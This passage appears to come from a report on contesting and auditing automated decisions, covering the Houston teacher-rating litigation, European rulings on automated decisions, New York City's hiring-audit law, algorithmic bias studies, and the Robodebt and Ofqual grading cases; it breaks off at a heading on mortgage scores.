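In 2011 the public school district in Houston, Texas, began rating teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. A software company, SAS, calculated the ratings with a statistical model, EVAAS, which compared the pupils' progress with the state average. The software divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and a figure below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. In 2012 the district set a goal of retaining no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

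A teacher facing dismissal had the right to a hearing, where she could have a representative and cross-examine witnesses, but she could not check her score. SAS kept its code and methods secret even from the district, which did not verify the scores itself. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more information than any teacher had.

The Houston district also had a reason not to correct a score it knew was wrong. Most systems allow a deployer to correct one case and ignore the fault behind it. But Houston's model compared teachers with one another, so changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

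The teachers' union sued, and the district asked the court to reject the claims without a trial. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the union continue with its claim that the hearings were unfair. The court relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested. It held that the teachers likewise needed a way to test the accuracy of the evidence against them.

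The district had argued that the constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. If the secrets and the rights were incompatible, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This remedy makes the deployer bear the consequences of choosing a secret system. A deployer that expects to lose such cases has a reason to ask vendors about access before it signs a contract.

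The union lost its other claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to serve any rational purpose. The constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", so a teacher could demand to know whether the software had calculated her score correctly, but not whether the score was a good measure of teaching. The two sides settled later that year without a trial. The decision rests on constitutional protections that cover only people with a legal claim to a government job, so a private company that rejected Ines would not owe her those protections.

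### Article 22 and the two European rulings

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies to private companies. It restricts decisions that rely "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Automated processing includes simple formulas as well as machine learning.

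If the logistics company were in the EU, its automatic rejection of Ines would be a good example of the solely automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. But a deployer can try to escape Article 22 by having a person sign each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had calculated a loan applicant's credit score, and a bank employee had then refused the loan. If only the refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 might apply to neither company, because a person had made that decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

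The more heavily a lender's staff rely on a score, the more likely the law is to treat the company that produced it as having made the decision, and to require that company to let people contest it. But a rejected borrower will struggle to show how heavily the staff relied on the score. Even the lender's override rate may not prove this, because staff can often agree with a score without depending on it.

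In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The Houston judge did not require the trade secrets to be disclosed, but objected to the policy that depended on them. The European approach may allow the system to stay in use because a court or regulator can examine the secrets.

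The court also indicated that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote find this type of explanation unreliable for detecting errors, particularly if the company chooses the example. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports further rights, including the right to test the model and to submit new facts. Their reading is reasonable, since the law lets people contest decisions, but neither ruling goes that far.

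In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would describe when companies may make automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to face them. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. People would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the result. The Parliament and the EU's member governments must approve the change. A separate amendment that took effect in July 2026 changed the AI Act, not Article 22.

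Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to have a deployer explain the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions in which a human had a real part. But it does not include a right to see the evidence or have anyone review the decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The main rules for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, so the right may be of little practical use until then.

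### Colorado changes its approach

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies that use AI in important decisions to assess each system when they introduced it, every year afterwards, and within 90 days of a substantial change. In May 2026 the state replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026), the new law drops the assessments and the duty to manage risks, and instead relies on notice, explanations of adverse outcomes and human review. People can also correct wrong data about themselves.

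This could be an improvement for someone like Ines. She would learn that the company used software and why it rejected her, and she could correct the missing five years and ask a person to look again. The old assessments might never have found her problem, because they focused on discrimination, and holding two job titles at one employer is not a protected characteristic.

Colorado's new law strengthens the conditions for an individual appeal, but it removes the duty that might have uncovered errors nobody appealed. It therefore relies much more on the people affected to find errors. Fifty applicants with the same defect in their records would each have to read the notice, recognise the mistake and ask for a correction. A biased formula is even harder to challenge this way, because every fact on file may be true and each applicant sees only one result.

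### Who appeals, and who benefits

Critics of individual appeals argue that they mainly help people with money, education and free time, and leave the system unchanged. There is a good deal of evidence for the first claim. In Stewart's collection, government agencies and well-funded public interest groups had obtained evidence in all 85 of their completed cases, while people with private lawyers sometimes had none. Yaver calls appealing an insurance decision "taxing on a good day" and notes that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard. Their relatives may have to learn the rules during a medical crisis.

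Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, illustrates the second part. The county's old formulas and manual adjustments overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid too much tax. Owners could appeal, but the bias lasted until the county changed the system. Liu estimates that a machine-learning model introduced in Chicago in 2021 removed about half of this bias. For a $200,000 home, this was worth roughly $660 a year relative to a $543,000 home. The estimate was nearly the same whether measured before or after appeals, so appeals did not undo the improvement. Appeals could still have been unfair if they favoured richer owners equally under both systems.

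Lawyers and campaigners can also use methods other than appeals. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) classifies disputes over AI systems, including lawsuits, open letters and employee walkouts, with outcomes such as settlements, reform and abandonment. But an appeal has an advantage over a protest because it comes with a file containing the facts, the decision and the reason for changing it.

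A deployer can look for patterns in those files. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many harms become visible only when someone combines individual reports, and that systems which only resolve each complaint have had limited effect. It compares aggregated reporting with the American database of suspected vaccine side effects, where the aim is to detect unusual patterns and a single report proves little. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a framework for identifying systemic harm from such reports.

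Suppose 4 per cent of the logistics company's applicants have held two job titles at one employer. The company receives 50 complaints about its hiring screen, and 20 come from this group. If the screen treated everyone alike and everyone were equally ready to complain, the company should expect about two complaints from the group. If the software were not at fault, these applicants would have to be 16 times as ready to complain as everyone else to explain the difference. The company can therefore be fairly sure that something is wrong, even though almost nobody complained. It can then search its files for other applicants in the group and correct their records too.

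Pooling complaints works less well if the people worst affected rarely complain. If the screen also misread foreign qualifications, but applicants who held them assumed that rejection was normal, the complaints would reveal only the problem with job titles. A lack of complaints is therefore not proof that a system has no faults.

Pooling results also helped in a case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company. According to Stewart, its hiring software systematically rejected applicants over 55. One applicant could not have shown this from a single rejection, but the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law compared results across applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

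### Making an appeal count for others

Medicare has many more appeals to learn from than any hiring company, but its regulator, CMS, lacks details about them. The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor, and investigate why nursing facility denials are so often overturned on appeal. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. It is running a pilot in 2026 to collect figures for each plan and service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. KFF expects useful data to take several years.

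With those data, CMS could require a check of unappealed denials whenever the reversal rate is high. Suppose independent clinicians reviewed 40 unappealed denials, chosen at random from a much larger set, and found 28 of them wrong. That is 70 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Applying that rate to the 82 unappealed denials in every 100 and adding the 17 reversals would put the total between roughly 63 and 86 wrong denials per 100, compared with 17 to 99 without the review. CMS could then require the insurer to reopen similar cases, including those of patients who had never heard of an appeal. The inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files, which could provide a first estimate if it includes enough unappealed denials.

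A trigger of this kind would also give insurers a reason to reject appeals they now accept, since every reversal would bring them closer to a check. Medicare limits this by automatically sending any denial the insurer upholds to an independent reviewer, who can still reverse it. If CMS counted those reversals too, the insurer could not keep its reversal rate down just by rejecting appeals. A hiring company or council could still keep its rate down this way if it hears its own appeals and nobody reviews its refusals.

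## Audits and the power to act on them

Unlike an appeal, an audit does not need somebody to suspect a mistake. An audit is a structured examination of a system's behaviour across many cases, and it can find patterns that no single case shows. Suppose a hiring screen advances 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women. At the men's rate, 100 more women would have advanced. None of the 800 rejected women can prove that she is one of the 100, because each sees only her own rejection. An auditor with all 2,000 results would quickly notice the gap, but could not identify the 100 women either, so finding the pattern does not correct anybody's result.

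### Who audits, what they see and what must follow

An organisation can audit its own system or pay an outsider to do it. Regulators, campaign groups and academics can also audit the system without taking the organisation's money.

Access determines what an auditor can find. An auditor with a list of results can compare results across groups. One who can also submit test cases can change a single fact about an applicant and see whether the score moves. An auditor would need the original CVs to discover that the software drops earlier job titles, as it did with Ines.

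Audits also differ in what has to happen after a bad result, which is often very little.

| Audit | Auditor | Access | What must follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Home Office's yearly check of IPIC | The deployer | A sample of data from the tool's features and rules | The Home Office decides |
| A bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 | An outsider, usually paid by the employer or vendor | Applicants' results by race and sex | The employer publishes a summary |
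| Eticas's audit of VioGén | An independent organisation | No access to the system | Nothing |
| The inspector general's review of Medicare Advantage denials | A government watchdog | Insurers' records | The regulator may accept or decline the recommendations |

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 is the best test of compulsory audits so far, because New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may use an automated tool in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per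 day.

*Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the law covers tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics, but only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. In practice, the employer judges whether any of these conditions applies.

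The law sets no minimum audit result, so an employer can publish very poor results and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, the rates are 30 and 25 per cent, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.83. The tool therefore passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory.

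Suppose that another 100 applicants did not state their sex. The auditor reports their number but leaves them out of the ratio. If all 100 were women and 10 advanced, the true rate for women is 60 out of 300, or 20 per cent. The ratio falls to 0.67 and the tool fails.

The larger gap is also harder to attribute to chance. The usual test divides the difference between two selection rates by its standard error, and statisticians conventionally treat a result of 1.96 or more as a sign that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The result is about 1.1 when the calculation leaves out the unrecorded women and 2.6 when it includes them.

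For tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, auditors count how many people in each group scored above the median. This can miss disparities in whom the employer selects. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the women's rate divided by the men's is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.25.

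### Eighteen employers out of 391

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law. Some may have had no such tool, while others may have decided that their recruiters gave its output too little weight for the law to apply. Two employers using the same software could reach opposite conclusions about this. An employer might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot conclude that the employer should have published one.

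Nearly all the impact ratios found were above 0.8. This could mean that most tools were fair, or that employers with bad results did not publish them. Employers had a reason to withhold bad results, because one violation lasting a whole year costs at most $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies.

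In 53 per cent of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 30 ratios and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one will, so a single low ratio is weak evidence against a tool.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *a* women are known to have applied, *s* of them advanced, and *x* applicants did not state their sex, the true selection rate for women lies between

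*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

In the earlier example, someone who knew only that 100 people had not stated their sex could say only that the women's rate was between 17 and 50 per cent. It would be 17 per cent if all 100 were women who failed, and 50 per cent if all were women who advanced. If the men's rate stayed at 30 per cent, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anything from 0.56 to 1.67.

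Under this method, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. That figure rests on an extreme assumption, since the unknown applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. When the researchers instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent. A published pass therefore proves little, though neither figure is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

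Some audits included no real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few records, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. One auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, so that audit could not show how the tool treats people.

### Ratios that pass only when pooled

Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from many companies and jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows what pooling can hide. It uses records of 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records came from pymetrics, a vendor that used machine-learning models to decide whether to recommend applicants based on how they played online games.

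Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which comfortably passes. But when each position with enough data was tested separately, 10.6 per cent failed for Black applicants, even after correcting for the number of positions tested. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions failed.

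Bana described the mechanism in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026): a tool might favour one group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, suppose each job has 100 Black and 100 White applicants:

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 | 60 | 1.33 |
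| Finance | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 120 | 120 | 1.00 |

The pooled figure is flawless, which is no help to the Black applicants for finance jobs.

The researchers could also follow applicants from one employer to another. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than expected if the decisions were independent. An audit at a single employer could not have found this.

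About 60 per cent of applicants had not stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the failures. They did not test whether the games predict performance at work, and selection rates cannot show this because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected auditor of public bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations. DLA Piper reports that the department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

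Nobody has confirmed these possible violations. They also come from companies that had published something, so they are not evidence about employers that hadn't.

Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, and the Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint process. Three-quarters of their test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

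The department replied that it saw no sign of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had reported. It also declined to investigate all 17 possible violations, though it might look at some. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings matches DLA Piper's.

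The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. That could mean much stricter enforcement of Local Law 144, though making it a priority does not guarantee penalties. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but leaves the rules for private employers unchanged.

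### A health score that measured cost

An audit in American health care came much closer to a repair, although no law required one. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial score to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The score, which did not use race, predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for their need for care.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores at one large hospital with patients' bills and medical records. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The hospital's Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had more difficulty getting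 care. The score therefore rated them as healthier than they were. Giving equally sick patients the same chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

An auditor who checked only whether the score predicted cost would have found little wrong, because Black and White patients with the same score had about the same costs. The researchers found the error because they had medical records, which gave them a measure of need that did not come from the score. The measure was imperfect, since people who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

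The researchers took the result to the vendor, which found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. New York's insurance and health regulators then wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the tool, asking it either to show that the score was not discriminatory or to stop using it.

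The 84 per cent figure comes from an experiment, so it does not show how many hospitals used a repaired score. Still, the audit identified a cause that an engineer could change, which an impact ratio alone cannot reveal.

### Auditors paid by the audited

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but they still earn a fee and presumably hope to be hired again the next year. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

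Defenders of paid audits can fairly compare them to audits of company accounts, which the company also pays for, but the comparison is strongest if somebody checks the auditors. The city could choose a few audits at random each year and have its own experts repeat them from the original data. The Comptroller's review suggests that even rereading the published summaries would reveal many problems.

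Payment does not explain every favourable result, either. Before Bommasani's study, researchers funded by pymetrics examined seven of its models and found that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. That may well be true, but a model that treats groups equally in its training data can still treat them unequally among later applicants. Bommasani's independent team also examined far more models.

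Independent auditors usually need the vendor's permission. To its credit, Pymetrics agreed that it could not edit or veto the research, but a vendor that expected an embarrassing result could refuse to be audited. Policymakers who want independent audits will therefore probably have to guarantee auditors access.

Employers that decide they are exempt are a harder problem, because better audits would not affect them. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place. A city could go further and require each large employer to file a short declaration that lists the hiring tools it uses and explains any exemption it claims. The city could act on a false declaration much more easily than on a missing web page.

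### Auditing every decision

A yearly audit can also be out of date for months if the vendor changes the tool the day after the auditor leaves. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes checking each decision as it happens. The software scores an applicant twice, first on the real data and then with race, sex, age and close substitutes for them set to the values of the most favoured group. The difference is

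Δ = *s*(actual data) − *s*(altered data)

where *s* is the score. If an applicant scores 28 on the real data and 66 on the altered data, Δ is −38. If the threshold lies between the two scores, the software flags the rejection, and a person can review it before the applicant hears anything.

Barach tested this on a simple statistical model trained on American census records, with high income standing in for passing the screen. About 0.9 per cent of decisions were rejections that the altered data would have reversed. Half of these rejections were among the 1 per cent of decisions with the largest differences, so a reviewer with 14,653 files could find about 66 of them by reading 147 files. A reviewer who picked files by group membership would have to read 32 per cent of the files to find as many.

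These figures show that the method is good at finding what it defines as bias, but not that a court or an experienced recruiter would agree with the definition. Barach also reports that reversing every flagged decision raised women's impact ratio only from 0.08 to 0.45. Much of the gap came from differences between men and women in education and working hours, which the method treats as legitimate qualifications.

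A more serious limit is that the method works only if the auditor has a relevant input to alter. The pymetrics models used data from games, and the health score did not use race. If the auditor does not know which inputs act as substitutes for race, Δ is zero for everyone and the audit misses the bias that researchers found in both systems by comparing groups. Checking each decision can therefore supplement group comparisons, especially by helping reviewers decide where to spend their limited time, but it cannot replace them.

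Neither method would have helped Ines, but an audit that compared randomly chosen CVs with the software's records would have. If 4 per cent of applicants have held two job titles at one employer, a random sample of 100 CVs would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs. Local Law 144 does not require this comparison.

### What a bad result should trigger

Strengthening the law by banning any tool with a ratio below 0.8 would be a mistake, because a fair tool can fall below that level by chance when few people apply. If 20 men and 20 women apply and a perfectly fair tool gives each of them an even chance, one sex will have a ratio below 0.8 about 46 per cent of the time. A ban would punish small employers at random and encourage large ones to pool their data until the low ratio disappeared.

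When a ratio is low and chance is unlikely to explain it, the employer could instead be required to investigate each job separately, then justify the difference or change the tool within a fixed time. The employer could also have to reconsider recent applicants for the jobs that failed. This would be expensive, but employers with evidence of a problem would bear the cost, and the requirement would give the vendor's customers a reason to demand that the vendor fix the tool.

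Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the different combinations other states have chosen. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, so a bad result has legal consequences there that it does not have under New York's audit law. Connecticut's rules, which take effect in October 2027, require notice but no bias audit, and they allow courts to consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination suits. Testing for bias may therefore give a Connecticut employer some protection, whereas a New York employer that publishes a bad audit may mainly be helping people who want to sue it.

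## Why some systems persist and others are withdrawn

An employer whose hiring screen fails an audit can repair it, replace it or stop using it. All three usually cost less in the first month than in the fifth year. By then the employer may have let recruiters go, connected the screen to other software and promised savings to its board. Even so, some organizations have dropped a system within days, while others have kept one despite losing hundreds of appeals.

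### What entrenchment is

A system becomes entrenched when it gets harder or more expensive to change or stop the longer it is used.

Suppose the logistics company could have cancelled its hiring screen in the first month for a £5,000 fee. Three years later, cancelling would cost £100,000, made up of the same fee, £60,000 to hire and train recruiters, £20,000 to convert records that only the vendor's software can read, and £15,000 to rebuild a link to the payroll system.

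User dependence accounts for only £60,000 of the £100,000 it would cost the company to remove the screen. The company would have to pay the rest even if it still had enough recruiters who could read CVs as well as ever. Removing the screen would also cost the same even if the recruiters hated it, so dependence is different from popularity. A system that is expensive to remove can be easy to change. For example, an engineer could lower this screen's threshold in a minute.

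### Where the cost comes from

A system can be harder to withdraw when other organisations also use it. In a 1989 model, the economist W. Brian Arthur studied competition between technologies that become more valuable to each user as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns.

Lenders choose one after another between two credit scores, A and B. Some lenders find A better for their business by £10,000 a year, and others prefer B by the same amount. Each lender already using a score adds £500 a year to its value for the next one, because more investors understand it and more staff have worked with it. A lender that prefers B will still choose A if

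£500 × (users of A − users of B) > £10,000

Once A leads by more than 20 lenders, every new lender chooses it, so the lead keeps growing. If the lenders arrived in random order, the winning score was a matter of chance and may be the worse one.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that markets rarely stay stuck with a clearly worse product, because somebody can profit by organising a switch. This argument is less convincing for systems that rank people. In credit scoring, for example, lenders would have to pay for the switch, but much of the benefit might go to borrowers.

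Replacing a system creates other difficulties for a deployer, even if nobody else uses the system. The deployer has to retrain staff and perhaps run both systems for a while. A long contract may include a fee for leaving early, and a vendor may store records in a format that no competitor can read. Scores don't transfer well either. A 0.60 from one vendor may mean something quite different from a 0.60 from another, so the deployer can no longer compare new applicants with old ones.

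The obstacles to withdrawing a score are hardest to remove when other institutions rely on it, for example to set prices or write rules, because the deployer cannot undo those arrangements alone.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People learn what harm a technology does only after it has become expensive to change. If the logistics company needs three years of results to be confident that its screen is bad, stopping will by then cost £100,000, when it would have cost £5,000 earlier. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasting and favouring technologies that stay cheap to correct.

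The dilemma may be worse for systems that rank people. In the dilemma, use eventually reveals the harm, but an employer can use a hiring screen for ten years without learning how the rejected applicants would have performed in the job.

### Why correction might come late

Entrenchment matters for correctability because of who pays for what. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The more an organisation relies on a system, the more it costs to stop.
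2. The people who would bear that cost decide whether to stop.
3. The people harmed by the system are scattered, and many do not know that it harmed them.
4. The organisation therefore corrects the system later than it would if it had to weigh all the harm.

A high cost of stopping can be a legitimate reason to continue, because the cost is real. But the deployer counts this cost in full and most of the harm hardly at all, as with the £15,000 repair that did not pay for itself. Entrenchment makes this worse each year, because as the cost of stopping rises, more harm has to reach the decision-makers to outweigh it.

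Each of these premises can fail. A deployer can keep its old procedure in working order, so that relying on the system makes it only slightly harder to withdraw. A court or legislature can decide whether to withdraw the system in the deployer's place. Everyone harmed may find out at the same time.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. The Department of Human Services took a benefit recipient's income from tax records, averaged it over the period it covered, and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. The department treated anyone who could not explain a discrepancy as owing a debt. Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest compensation deal, gives this account in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

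Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Their average earnings over the whole year are A$1,000 a fortnight. The rule would treat them as having hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, even though they truthfully reported no income.

Officials knew about the problem before the launch, so Collingridge's dilemma does not explain how this began. In late 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out the warning and said that the way of assessing income would not change.

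The government expected the package containing the Robodebt scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives a target of A$4.7 billion, probably because that figure includes later budget measures. The scheme lost money. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, estimated that the scheme cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, according to passages read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

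People who appealed to an administrative tribunal often won. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten told parliament that the Commission had found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected income averaging. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney gave the first detailed reasons for calling the debts unlawful. Shorten was a political opponent of the governments that ran the scheme, but Beach also refers to many such decisions.

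The department neither appealed nor changed the rule. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have moved the dispute to a higher level of the tribunal, where the decisions would have become public. By accepting each loss, the department kept the tribunal's reasoning from the public. The 424 wins against the department amounted to about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt, so it could lose them all with little effect on the scheme.

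The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, but the scheme continued until November 2019. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

Robodebt supports the argument about late correction but requires two changes to it. First, the victims knew they had been harmed, because each had received a demand for money. They did not know how many others had challenged their debts and won, much as the subpostmasters accused because of Horizon could not see one another's shortfalls. Second, user dependence probably had little to do with the delay. Staff could still have asked people for payslips, and at least one frontline worker, Colleen Taylor, raised her concerns with the head of the department.

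The obstacles to stopping were mainly financial and political. Ministers would have had to give up savings they had already announced, and admitting that the rule was unlawful would have meant repaying the money. The amount to be repaid grew by an average of about A$14 million a month. A harmful scheme can therefore become harder to stop the longer it runs, because the compensation owed for the harm keeps rising.

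Compensation came later still. Victims filed a class action in November 2019 and settled for about A$112 million, and a court approved the settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen, and these supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. People who repaid unlawful debts can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment. The last assessed payments are due by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

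The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing tribunal decisions that have significant legal or policy implications and bringing them to the attention of senior officials. This would make it harder for an agency to lose hundreds of cases without the public or senior officials noticing, although officials who already know about a problem can still choose not to fix it.

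### Four days in August 2020

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, withdrew its grading model four days after the first A-level results came out. Exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so schools submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual adjusted the grades with a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results. Whieldon reported in *Confirmed A level and GCSE pupils to get teacher grades* that nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades students received on 13 August were lower than the schools had submitted. On 17 August Ofqual's chair, Taylor, announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that students would get the schools' grades instead.

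Taylor later described the final weekend to the House of Commons Education Committee (*The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). On Saturday afternoon Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams. The Education Secretary objected that evening, and Ofqual's board met at about ten o'clock. By Sunday evening the board had decided that using teachers' grades was the only orderly option.

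The harm was unusually visible. Taylor gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss it in the exam. A model that reproduces this pattern has to give 200 students a lower grade for an exam they never sat, and all 1,000 can reasonably consider themselves A students. The real students learned their grades on the same morning, many could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and they and their families were already connected through their schools.

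The grades also produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve, as Williamson (2020), then Education Secretary, said in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*. Robodebt appeals arrived over several years, and the department could settle them one at a time. When thousands arrive together, with university places at stake, replacing every grade may be easier than reviewing each one.

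The replacement was also ready, because the schools' grades were already on file. Nobody had yet cut staff or built other systems around the model. Scotland had abandoned its own version on 11 August and Wales did so shortly before England, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Ministers in London could therefore see that withdrawal was possible.

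These conditions occurred together, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most. Comparison with Robodebt suggests that visible harm and a known alternative are not enough to get a system withdrawn. Critics had made Robodebt's faults public by early 2017, and the department could have gone back to checking actual earnings. But that meant collecting evidence for each person and giving up expected revenue, whereas Ofqual could replace every grade at once without losing money.

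### A second score for American mortgages

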